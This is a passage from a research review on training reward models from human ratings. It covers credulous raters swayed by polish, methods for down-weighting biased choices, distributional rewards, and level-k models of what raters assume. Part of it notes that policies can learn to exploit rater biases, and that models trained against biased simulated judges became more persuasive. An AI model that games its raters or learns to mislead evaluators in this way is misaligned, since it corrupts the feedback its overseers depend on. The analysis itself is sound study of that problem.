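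| Number of raters | 21 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 23 | 13 |
| Chance that such a rater is credulous, after step 1 | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

The company does not know the true shares or the true gap in quality, so suppose it starts by guessing that half the raters are credulous and that the gap is one point. Step 1 then gives the chances in the last row of the table. In step 2, the company adds up those chances over all 100 raters and gets an estimate of 51 credulous raters. It then weights each choice by the chance that the rater was informed. The polished answer wins 20% of the weighted vote, which implies a gap of 1.4 points. A second round gives 55 credulous raters and a gap of 1.6, and later rounds settle close to the true values of 60 and 2. The Bradley-Terry model, fitted to the same 500 choices, gives a gap of only 0.05.

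This works because the company starts with a record of who made each choice, a measure of each answer's polish, and the correct rule for how credulous raters respond to polish. Some raters must also be able to see the answers' quality. If all 100 were credulous, their choices would depend only on polish, and no calculation could recover quality from them.

The calculation would also classify raters who simply like polished answers as credulous. If levels vary between tasks, the company would have to repeat it for each type of task, such as medical questions and code. Milli and Dragan's result on prediction and inference also applies, so the company would still need to check the scores on answers of known quality.

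### Reliability instead of levels

Several tested methods have the same structure but estimate how reliable each rater is. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each crowdworker a rationality parameter and use EM to estimate these parameters together with the scores. On real and synthetic data, their algorithm outperformed several alternatives and handled spammers and adversarial workers well. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) also models quality and reliability jointly, for raters who rush, guess or lose focus. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do the same for AI judges.

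Such methods don't require a description of the raters' biases, so they are much easier to use than a mixture of levels. But they have no separate measure of quality, so they count raters as reliable when their choices fit the estimated scores. In the example with 100 raters, suppose that reliability cannot be negative and that each rater makes many choices. The best fit then treats the credulous raters as clicking at random and follows the informed ones, although they are a minority, because they choose more consistently. This is the right result, but if credulous raters made up more than about 75% of the total, the best fit would follow them instead and treat the informed raters as clicking at random.

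Allowing negative reliability lets the method spot adversarial workers, but it also makes the scores ambiguous. If the company reverses the sign of every score and every rater's reliability, the model predicts exactly the same choices. The company needs something besides the choices to rule out the reversed version, such as an assumption that most workers are competent. That assumption is doubtful for pairs where most raters are credulous.

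*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) applies EM to individual labels as well as annotators. It estimates the probability that each label reflects the true preference and weights the label by that probability in training. Suppose an annotator who is right 80% of the time picks an answer that has a 30% chance of being the better one, given the current scores. The label has a $0.24/(0.24+0.14) = 63\%$ chance of being right. If an equally reliable annotator picked the other answer, that label would have a 90% chance. So if the current scores already reflect a credulous majority, correct labels from the minority get lower weights than the majority's labels.

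### Earlier attempts to learn or model biases

A company could try to learn the biases from data instead of writing down a rule for each one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and half of them also made partly random choices. A neural network learned how these people planned, and the researchers then inferred the rewards that would explain their behaviour. They scored each method by the percentage of the maximum reward that an ideal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

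| How the learner modelled the person | Overconfident person | Overconfident, noisy person | Average over 12 kinds of person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, assumes perfect planning | 88% | 7% | 67% |
| Neural network, assumes noisy planning | 71% | 84% | 80% |
| Neural network, learns from tasks with known rewards | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Neural network, starts from near-perfect planning and adjusts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
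| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 98% | 9% | 72% |

Learning people's biases helped on average, but the neural network planned only approximately. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from this approximation outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Their results support this conclusion when people chose without noise, since the exact calculation then did best even though it ignored their biases. When choices were noisy, the learned models usually did as well as the exact calculation or much better.

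Both ways of learning needed extra information or assumptions, because behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their biases. One used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The other started from the assumption that people plan fairly well, and its average score fell to 3% when the researchers removed that assumption. For a reward model, the equivalent of known rewards would be a large set of answers whose quality experts have established.

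*Human irrationality* used simulations to test what happens when a model of a person's bias is slightly wrong. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than the usual assumption of noisy rationality. Even a model with the wrong type of bias could help. For example, when a simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, a model that instead assumed they discounted the future too heavily beat the noisy-rationality model. The noisy-rationality model sometimes did worse than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether.

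A more surprising result of the same simulations was that a biased person can reveal more about their goals than a rational one, if the learner has the right model of the bias. In a driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver who wants to go fast tries to overtake. Credulity does not seem to be informative in this way, because a rater who judges entirely by polish makes the same choice regardless of quality.

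A more recent paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggests modelling what evaluators believe an AI system did, so that a developer can interpret their feedback correctly. It analyses when the feedback would remain ambiguous, and introduces a weaker condition, "belief model covering", under which the developer does not need a precise model of the beliefs. Its suggestion for putting this into practice, using the internal representations of large AI models, is preliminary.

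### Giving suspect choices less influence

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the Bradley-Terry formula but set a separate rationality parameter for every choice. An AI judge estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and the parameter is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ (theta) is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. In the main experiment, $\theta$ was 0.40 and $k$ was 30. A choice with a 20% chance of bias then has a $\beta$ of nearly 1, a choice at the threshold has 0.5, and a choice with a 60% chance of bias has 0.002.

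Horter and colleagues simulated biased raters instead of using human ones. They used a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to reveal 29 biases, such as anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. They paired the correct answer to each question with an answer that showed the bias. They gave each training question three labels that marked the biased answer as better and one that marked the correct answer as better. They then trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a policy, and tested how often the policy picked the correct answer to new questions.

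The untrained policy was right 42.4% of the time. After training with $\beta$ fixed at 1, it was right about 1.8% of the time, so it had learned the biased labels almost perfectly. With the adjusted $\beta$, it was right 67.6% of the time. Other fixed values and random values of $\beta$ did no better than 1. The advantage of the adjusted version remained when the researchers changed the mix of labels:

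| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, fixed $\beta$ | Correct answers, adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A little algebra explains most of these results. Suppose each correct label has weight $w_c$ in training and each biased label has weight $w_b$. With three biased labels for each correct one, the fitted gap in favour of the correct answer is

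$$r(\text{correct}) - r(\text{biased}) = \ln\frac{w_c}{3\,w_b}$$

The gap is positive only if a correct label weighs more than three times as much as a biased one. Fixed weights could not have met this condition because they treat both kinds of label alike, and random weights fail because they do the same on average. The formula for $\beta$ is steep, so if the judge divides 100% between the two answers, a split of 52% to 48% is enough to produce the required difference.

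Horter and colleagues describe their method as reducing the weight of biased choices, but in their main experiment $\beta$ is inside the logistic function. The two versions penalise a reward model differently for a poor fit to a choice:

$$\text{as a weight: } -\beta \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} \qquad\qquad \text{inside: } -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ (delta) is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the other. If biased labels outnumber correct ones three to one, the correct answer scores higher in both versions only when the $\beta$ of correct labels is more than three times that of biased ones. The size of the fitted gap differs, however. With a $\beta$ of 0.9 for correct labels and 0.1 for biased ones, the gap is 1.1 points if $\beta$ weights each label's loss and 1.7 points if $\beta$ multiplies $\Delta$.

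The choice between using $\beta$ as a weight and putting it inside the logistic function matters more when every choice on a pair is suspect. Suppose 73% of raters pick Y and the company gives all their choices a $\beta$ of 0.1. Using $\beta$ as a weight leaves Y one point ahead, although the pair has less influence on the rest of the reward model. Putting it inside the logistic function leaves Y ten points ahead, because a low $\beta$ there implies that the raters are very noisy, and such raters would pick Y 73% of the time only if it were far better. That inference is right for random error but badly wrong for credulity, so a company that wants to reduce the influence of biased choices should probably use $\beta$ as a weight.

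The method's success depends heavily on the AI judge's accuracy. The judge identified the more biased answer in 82% of validation pairs, but its accuracy varied by type of bias. Compared with the fixed $\beta$, the policy improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, and by at most one point on the four types where it was less than 55% accurate. The average of 67.6% therefore combines near-complete success on most biases with almost none on others.

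This pattern makes sense if the reward model learns roughly one rule for each type of bias. Suppose there are three biased labels for each correct one, the judge is right on a share $a$ of the questions, and its verdicts almost entirely determine which labels count. The correct and biased labels that count are then in the ratio $a$ to $3(1-a)$, so the correct ones outweigh the biased ones only if $a$ is above 75%. With five biased labels for each correct one, the threshold rises to 83%, which would explain why the policy did worse in that test.

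Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about weak judges. They added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and found that the weights still favoured correct labels on average. But they did not retrain the policy with these weights, and a slight advantage is not enough to overcome a three-to-one majority. They also note that ineffective judging did not make results worse than a fixed $\beta$, although at 1.8% the results had little room to get worse.

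It is also unclear what the human labels would add. In this dataset one answer is always correct and the other always biased, so a judge that can spot the biased answer has also identified the correct one. Following the judge would have been right on about 82% of the validation pairs, better than the trained policy did on the test questions. A comparison with a reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts would have shown whether the labels helped. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because it tended to pick the wrong answer for some types and the researchers had to reverse its scores.

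On a second, much smaller dataset of 205 questions, the policy was right 49% of the time with the adjusted $\beta$ and about 10% of the time with a fixed one. Accuracy was 9% when $\beta$ depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias. That version gives the same $\beta$ to correct and biased choices on a question, so it cannot overturn the majority.

Estimating how reliable an annotator is on each question may still help when a dataset contains easier questions. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's choice is likely to match their true values. According to Horter and colleagues, the adjustment relies on signs of difficulty, such as the time an annotator spent or an AI model's estimate. Singhal and colleagues found that the resulting reward models gave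 more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. If annotators can recognise errors on easy questions, a reward model can learn from those questions that accuracy matters and apply this to hard ones. Horter and colleagues' test had no such easy questions, because biased labels outnumbered correct ones throughout.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A company that cannot tell which raters are wrong might at least want to know where they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the reward model predicts an average $\mu$ (mu) and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

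$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the scale into a fixed set of scores and predicts a probability for each. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread does not disappear with more data, because it represents lasting differences in how people judge the answer.

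The method also calculates $r^2$, the share of variation in a dataset's scores that the answers themselves explain. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. With the first version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop revealed that the combined data came from people applying different standards, although the reward model had no information about which standard each person had applied.

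A cautious company can then train its policy on a low estimate of each answer's score instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the score that an answer had only a 1% chance of falling below. They tested this method with the same trick prompts they had used on standard reward models.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
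|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, using the low estimate | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores did not help by itself, and the average scores were somewhat worse than the standard ones. The improvement came from using the low estimate. The researchers used real raters' choices, but they tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with those models.

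The method could protect against a majority that is wrong because it is credulous. Suppose 90% of raters are credulous and value answer Y at 7, while the other 10% see its true quality of 4. All raters value answer X at 6. Y has the higher average, 6.7, but its low estimate is 4, so a cautious policy would choose X. The company would not need to know anything about levels in advance, or which rater made which choice.

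The protection fails if every rater is credulous, because there is then no disagreement to detect. It can also penalise good answers such as Answer Z, which is as good as it looks but would have a low estimate of 4.5 if some raters were too sceptical of its polish. The spread does not show which raters are right, or whether they disagree because of credulity, taste or carelessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers look closely at the answers with the largest spread, which seems a better use of the method here than automatic caution.

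### Training raters and asking better questions

A company can also try to get raters to choose the way its model assumes they do, rather than change the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people who compared short clips of a delivery vehicle moving across a grid. The main aim was to steer them towards one of two standards. "Partial return" adds up the rewards within a clip, while "regret" measures how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has done well by partial return, but by regret, buying the ticket was still a mistake.

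Everyone learned the value of each object on the grid before judging. Some people then saw each clip's total under one of the standards, and some learned to calculate it themselves. For others, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Change | People per group | Did choices fit the intended standard better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
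|---|---|---|---|
| Show the totals | 39–43 | Yes, for both | Yes, for both |
| Teach people to calculate them | 10 | Yes, for both | For regret only |
| Teach them, then switch to a different game | 10 | For partial return only | Yes, for both |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly, and significantly only for partial return | Yes, for both |

A further test changed the question in a game with random outcomes. One wording was meant to steer people towards a third standard, based on where the vehicle ended up, but it moved them significantly towards regret instead. People may therefore interpret a question differently than its author intended.

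Teaching people to use partial return made their choices more predictable, but the reward function learned from those choices was worse. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in what partial return can reveal. It is a small example of better prediction going with worse inference. People taught to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating when they then had to learn a new game, and their choices fitted regret no better than those of people without the training.

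The experiment's participants knew what every object was worth and only had to learn how to combine the values. It therefore did not test the main difficulty with credulous raters, which is that they misjudge the values themselves. Asking raters about accuracy instead of preference might stop them from rewarding style they merely enjoy, but it would not help those who take style as evidence of accuracy. The researchers also point out that the standards they compared mostly agree when people judge single answers from a chatbot. Their method should matter more for long tasks with many steps.

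### Confidence, discussion and expert checks

UK AISI lists several other changes to rating as open questions, including whether to give more weight to choices that raters are confident about. This weighting makes group estimates more precise in other settings. For credulous raters, its effect depends on how convincing a response's polish is.

Suppose 60% of raters are credulous and 40% can see that answer X is two points better than answer Y. If Y is one point more polished than X, Y gets 49% of the votes. Weighting each vote by the rater's confidence, measured in log-odds, cuts Y's share to 38%, because the informed raters are more confident. But if Y is three points more polished, the credulous raters are more confident, and Y gets 62% of the unweighted vote and 70% of the weighted vote. A company could check which case applies by comparing raters' confidence with their accuracy on answers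 of known quality.

Pooling several raters' choices has a similar weakness. In the earlier mixture of credulous and sceptical raters, taking the majority vote of groups of three would raise the worse answer's share from 54.6% to 57%.

Discussion could do better than voting if one informed rater can show the others their mistake. When 40% of raters are informed, 78% of groups of three include at least one informed rater, but that rater might give in to two confident colleagues. UK AISI notes that discussion can greatly improve the accuracy of groups, but it is not yet known whether it does so for raters of AI answers. UK AISI also asks whether raters would benefit from more time or from AI assistants, which people may ignore or follow too readily.

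Expert checks are more promising if experts choose the right pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that telling careful annotators from slightly careless ones could take hundreds of checks per annotator. Credulity should be much easier to detect, because credulous and informed raters choose very differently when the worse answer is more polished. A company could give each rater five pairs like X and Y, and class as credulous anyone who picked the polished answer at least three times. Under the hypothetical choice rates used above, this would correctly identify 88% of credulous raters and 99% of informed ones. The company could also use these pairs to set the starting values for a mixture-of-levels model.

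### Simulated raters

A company might want to test its corrections on simulated raters, because real raters are expensive and nobody knows their true levels. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models revise their beliefs as people do. They turned criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 into games in which a prosecutor presents evidence in three rounds and a language model plays the court.

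The researchers gave the language models equations for different ways of handling evidence. In one of them, named after the economist David Grether, two exponents distort Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$$

Bayes' rule is the case where both exponents are 1. (This $\beta$ is not the rationality parameter.) Suppose a rater thinks one answer in five is excellent, so the old odds are 1 to 4. The rater also thinks polish is four times as common among excellent answers as among others. By Bayes' rule, a polished answer has a 50% chance of being excellent. A rater who gives too little weight to how rare excellent answers are ($\alpha = 0.5$) would say 67%, and one who gives too little weight to the polish ($\beta = 0.5$) would say 33%.

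Large language models could often follow such equations from a prompt alone. When the strongest evidence for guilt came first, GPT-5 convicted after the first round in 87% of cases if told to follow Bayes' rule, but in only 26% if told to stay close to a fixed belief. The same instruction did not work equally well in every model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 convicted less often in that round when told to discount evidence that conflicted with their existing view, but Llama 3.3 70B convicted more often. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did not follow the equations consistently.

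Cheng and colleagues then trained three small models on the equations, rewarding answers close to the calculated beliefs. The table shows the models' average error on new cases, on a belief scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New settings of familiar equations, before → after | New equations, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.27 → 0.17 | 0.26 → 0.25 |
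| Mistral 7B | 0.28 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.18 |

For familiar equations, training cut the error by 26.5% on average. The remaining errors were still large, since an error of 0.17 could mean stating a belief of 67% where the equation gives 50%. The models tested on new equations had trained only on Grether's equation. They transferred best to Bayes' rule, a special case of Grether's equation, and worst to motivated reasoning. A company therefore could not assume that a model trained to imitate one bias would imitate another.

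Some evidence suggests that the simulations resemble real decisions. The researchers estimated Grether's exponents from verdicts in 446 court sessions, covering more than 56,000 cases. The stronger language models matched the real verdicts more often when prompted with these exponents than with a persona description, by roughly 4.7–9.1%. However, estimating the exponents requires a record of real decisions, and verdicts from historical courts are very different from choices between chatbot answers.

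The equations are not level-k models because they describe how people handle evidence, not what people assume about the person presenting it. A level-k version would need instructions such as "assume the writer is honest" or "assume the writer expects you to believe this". Researchers could use it to generate choices from simulated raters whose levels they had set, then check whether the mixture-of-levels calculation recovers those levels. This would test the calculation, but not whether real raters reason in levels.

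Training a policy on simulated credulous raters might also make it better at misleading real raters. Cheng and colleagues trained small models as prosecutors, some against courts that followed Bayes' rule and others against courts with a mixture of biases. Those trained against biased courts became more persuasive, changing the court's beliefs by 2.5–12% more on average, even when the court was GPT-5-mini, which they had not trained against.

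## What level 0 is taken to be, and how much depends on it

Every prediction of a level-k model depends on what its level-0 player does, because all the higher levels build on it. In the guessing game, where players aim for two thirds of the average, a guess of 22 looks like level 2 if level-0 players average 50, level 1 if they average 33, and level 3 if they average 75. A researcher who is wrong about level 0 will therefore be wrong about how many steps of reasoning the other players take.

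Predictions sometimes depend less on what level 0 is taken to be. *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019) mentions a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each receives the amount requested, plus a large bonus for requesting exactly one shekel less than the other. Arad and Rubinstein assumed that a level-0 player requests 20, so a level-1 player requests 19. If level-0 players chose at random instead, 19 would still be the best request as long as the bonus was above 10 shekels. As Crawford and colleagues point out about a similar model, level 0 matters only by determining which choice is best against it. The exact probabilities of level-0 choices matter more if some people really are at level 0, or if higher levels choose noisily.

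Economists mostly use three versions of the level-0 player. In games about numbers or payoffs, it chooses at random. In games where some options stand out, it favours those options. In games with messages, it tells the truth and believes what it hears, like the credulous rater.

The evidence that level-0 players choose at random is mixed. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe two experiments with the guessing game. In one, Marina Agranov and colleagues gave people a reason to choose quickly and let them revise their choice later. The early guesses did not differ significantly from random ones. In the other, Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski had teammates send each other arguments for a guess, and the level-0 guesses in those arguments differed significantly from random ones. People who reasoned further also had a fairly accurate idea of what level-0 players would propose.

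### Salient options in hide-and-seek

Random choice cannot explain how people play a simple hide-and-seek game. A hider picks one of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A, and a seeker wins by picking the same box. In equilibrium, both choose each box a quarter of the time. In experiments by Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller, both hiders and seekers favoured the third box, the "central A", and seekers favoured it more than hiders did.

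Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri proposed a level-k explanation in 2007, which Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, sets out again. Level-0 players favour boxes that stand out. B does so because it is the odd one, and the end boxes because of their position, so level-0 players choose the central A least. In the version that fitted best, the end boxes stand out most. The higher levels then choose as follows:

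| Level | Hider | Seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central A | Either end |
| 2 | Central A or B | Central A |
| 3 | Anywhere except central A | Central A or B |
| 4 | Either end | Anywhere except central A |

If 20% of players are at level 1, 30% at level 2, 30% at level 3 and 20% at level 4, and players choose at random between equally good boxes, then 35% of hiders and 45% of seekers choose the central A, which reproduces the pattern. With a random level 0, every box would be equally good for a level-1 player, and the model would predict 25% for both hiders and seekers.

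Crawford and Iriberri also tried their model on a card game by Barry O'Neill, in which players choose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. They kept the same share of players at each level as in hide-and-seek and assumed that the ace and joker stand out. The model explained why people played the joker so often in the first five rounds.

### Whether level 0 carries over between games

Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, were not convinced by the hide-and-seek result. They counted 18 patterns that the data could have shown, which differed in the boxes hiders and seekers favoured and in which role had the stronger favourite. Crawford and Iriberri's approach could have produced seven of these with plausible settings, so its success in producing the observed pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Crawford replies that letting the data decide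 which boxes stand out most adds only one yes-or-no choice to the model.

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues then ran a test in which they did not have to guess what stands out. They had 280 students choose among four or eight boxes, one of which had an odd label, such as "love" alongside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Some students were hiders or seekers, and others played in pairs that won by choosing the same box (coordinators) or different boxes (discoordinators).

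If level 0 responds only to the labels, it should behave the same way in all four roles. Coordinators at every level choose whatever level 0 chooses most. They chose the odd label 79% of the time with four boxes and 76% with eight, so level 0 must favour it. The other roles should then follow a simple pattern:

- Level-1 players choose the odd label only as seekers.
- Level-2 players choose it only as discoordinators.
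- Level-3 players choose it only as hiders.
- Level-4 players choose it in all three roles.

Whatever the mixture of levels, the average across the three roles should be at least one third. The actual averages were 22% with four boxes and 16% with eight. Allowing for errors at the rate coordinators made them lowers the predicted minimums to 31% and 28%, still well above the actual averages.

Crawford objects that even a naive person can tell a game about matching someone from a game about avoiding them, so level 0 need not be the same in both. People who want to coordinate may also ask which rule would work best if both players followed it, which is not level-k reasoning. This defence of the hide-and-seek model is plausible, but it makes level-k theory less useful for prediction. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues point out that if level 0 varies with the strategic features of a game, the theory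 already assumes some of the strategic thinking it was supposed to explain. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest another possibility, that the mixture of levels differs between games.

Small changes to a single game can matter too. In unpaid trials that Crawford and colleagues describe, pairs of people tried to choose the same building, either the famous Sears Tower or a little-known building across the street. When matching on either building had the same payoff, 90% chose the Sears Tower. Only about 60% did when one player got 101 for matching on the Sears Tower and 100 for matching on the other building, and the other player got the reverse. The chance that two players matched fell from 82% to 52%. Crawford and colleagues explained similar results by letting level 0 respond to payoffs as well as labels.

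A company that measures raters' starting point on one task, such as summaries, may therefore be wrong to assume it for another, such as code. Even a change in how the company pays raters might shift their starting point.

### Fitting level 0 to data

Researchers can also estimate level 0 instead of choosing it by intuition. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this with 13,863 choices from 142 two-player games. They built level 0 from simple rules that don't involve predicting the other player, such as choosing the option with the best possible payoff, the best worst case or the fairest possible outcome. They tested the resulting models on games they had left out of the fitting.

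Defining level 0 by a combination of four rules greatly improved the predictions of a level-k model, a cognitive hierarchy model and a cognitive hierarchy model with noisy choice. The first two had predicted less well and improved the most, so the three ended up much closer in accuracy and the choice between them mattered less for these games.

It also changed the estimated share of people at level 0. The median estimate was 32% with a random level 0, 37% with the four rules, and 58% with a version that also took account of how large the payoffs were. Wright and Leyton-Brown take this as evidence against the common view that level 0 exists only in other players' minds. But all three estimates are based on the same choices, so the reliability of the 58% figure depends on the rules used to produce it.

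GameNet, a 2016 neural network, learned level 0 from data. It predicted better than earlier models and did best with no higher levels. This result does not rule out that people reason in levels, because *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026) proves that the part of GameNet meant to represent level 0 can itself predict an opponent's choice and respond to it. That part could therefore have been reproducing the reasoning assigned to higher levels.

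The network ElementaryNet prevents this by first reducing the two players' payoffs in each outcome to one number. If that number is the sum, an outcome that gives one player 3 and the other 1 looks the same as one that gives them 1 and 3. The network can still look for outcomes that are good for both players, but it cannot work out which outcomes the opponent prefers and then choose a best response.

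d'Eon and colleagues tested the network on 26,553 choices from 366 games:

- With higher levels added, ElementaryNet predicted about as well as GameNet, and far better than a model with a random level 0.
- Without higher levels, it did worse than the model with a random level 0. This is good evidence that people in these games do respond to what they expect others to do.
- When its level 0 could see only the player's own payoffs, most of the improvement disappeared.
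- The fitted models put more than 70% of people at level 0, compared with 33% for the model with a random level 0.

A model with one level above level 0 predicted about as well as a model with three. In an earlier version of *ElementaryNet*, from 2025, adding a second or third level made predictions substantially worse, so such comparisons may depend on details of the fitting.

A company that modelled its raters could run into GameNet's problem. A flexible neural network might learn to discount polish that seems suspicious, and the company would then count that scepticism as part of level 0. A restriction like ElementaryNet's might let the level-0 part see the two answers but not information about how the writer was trained. Only the higher levels could then respond to that information.

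### Four starting points for raters

The rules in these models use payoff tables, which raters do not have. A level-0 rater might instead click at random, choose the first answer, choose the longer one, or assume that a polished answer is a good one. Some evidence supports the last two. Length had a large effect on votes at Arena, and crowdworkers missed more errors in answers with an authoritative tone. There is less reason to expect raters to choose the first answer. In Hargreaves Heap and colleagues' games, people picked the first of four boxes between 22% and 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance, though reading two long answers is a different task.

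The earlier answers X and Y show how much depends on the choice of level 0. X is two points better, and Y is one point more polished. Suppose Y is also longer and appears first. As before, 40% of raters can see the quality, and they pick Y 12% of the time. The other 60% are at level 0.

| What level-0 raters do | Level-0 raters who pick Y | All raters who pick Y | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
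| Click at random | 50% | 35% | Allow for a fixed rate of random clicks |
| Choose the first answer | 100% | 65% | Show the pair in both orders |
| Choose the longer answer | 100% | 65% | Adjust for length |
| Take polish at face value | 73% | 49% | Adjust for polish |

Now suppose the company knows that 60% of raters are at level 0 but has to guess which rule they follow. It subtracts the choices it expects from those raters and uses the remaining choices to estimate how much better X is than Y. The correct estimate is 2 points, and a negative estimate means that Y looks better.

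| What level-0 raters really do | No correction | Company assumes random clicks | Company assumes they choose the longer answer | Company assumes they take polish at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click at random | 0.6 | **2.0** | Impossible | Impossible |
| Choose the first answer | −0.6 | −1.9 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Choose the longer answer | −0.6 | −1.9 | **2.0** | −0.1 |
| Take polish at face value | 0.1 | 0.1 | Impossible | **2.0** |

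Correcting for the wrong level-0 rule can be worse than not correcting at all. If level-0 raters choose the longer answer but the company assumes they click at random, it concludes that 87% of the informed raters prefer Y, and the correction moves its estimate from 0.6 points in Y's favour to 1.9. In the cells marked "impossible", the assumed rule predicts more votes for Y than Y received, so the company would at least notice that something was wrong.

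The table also shows that adjusting for length gives the right result when raters choose the first answer, but only because Y happens to be both first and longer. If the company swapped the order, these raters would all choose X, and the length adjustment would fail. Researchers can tell such rules apart by varying order, length and polish independently.

The behaviour of the higher levels depends on which level 0 is assumed. If level-0 raters click at random, training on their choices gives the policy no reason to change its style, so a rater who anticipates the policy's behaviour should discount nothing. The same is true if they choose the first answer and the company randomises the order. If they choose longer answers, the policy learns to write at length, and the higher-level rater should discount length. Polish should likewise be discounted if level-0 raters trust it, because the policy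 learns to be polished. Calling a rater "sceptical" is therefore unclear unless level 0 is specified, since it determines what the rater is sceptical about.

### A starting point that moves

A correct level 0 may become incorrect because training changes the answers that raters see. For example, if raters choose the longer answer, the policy can learn from them to make every answer long. The rule that the company estimated from earlier data will then not show how raters choose among these long answers.

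Raters change as well. In the first five rounds of O'Neill's card game, people played the ace much less often than equilibrium predicts, but over all 105 rounds they played it more often than predicted. Crawford and colleagues attribute the reversal to learning. Raters who see thousands of answers from one policy may similarly learn to recognise the phrases it uses most and stop being impressed by them.

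People's choices can shift even without feedback. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had hiders and seekers swap roles halfway through, and never told them how well they had done. With eight boxes, seekers chose the odd label 25% of the time in the first half and 16% in the second. The researchers suggest that people who had just avoided the odd label as hiders expected others to avoid it too. A contractor who has written example answers for a company might likewise expect the policy to write as they do.

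An outdated correction for polish can reverse a correct preference. Suppose raters can see quality but initially add one point for each unit of polish, and the company learns to subtract it. Later, raters add only a quarter of a point per unit. They compare two answers, one of which is a point better and two units more polished. The log-odds of raters choosing the better answer are $1 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5$, so 82% of them correctly choose it. The company still subtracts two points for polish and concludes that this answer is half a point worse. To avoid this, it would have to re-estimate the correction as the policy and the raters change.

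Familiarity can also make levels harder to interpret. A rater who first distrusts a phrase because of how the policy was trained may later dislike it out of habit, without thinking about the policy. The rater's choices would look the same, but a higher-level response would have become part of their level 0.

### Why choices alone cannot settle the matter

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that, in general, no amount of data on a person's behaviour would reveal the right level 0. They describe behaviour as the result of a set of preferences and a "planner", whatever process turns those preferences into actions. Many pairs of preferences and planners produce exactly the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot reveal which pair is true.

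For raters, suppose that 73% choose Y over X. This corresponds to log-odds of 1 in Y's favour, and we can always write

$$\text{log-odds for Y} = \text{(value of Y} - \text{value of X)} + \text{error in favour of Y}$$

Several explanations fit equally well:

- Raters value Y one point more than X and make no systematic error.
- They value X two points more, but their error adds three points to Y.
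- They value both equally and have a habit of choosing polished answers.
- They value X one point more and tend to choose the opposite of what they want.

As with the effect of length on Arena votes, more choices would make the 73% more precise without separating these explanations.

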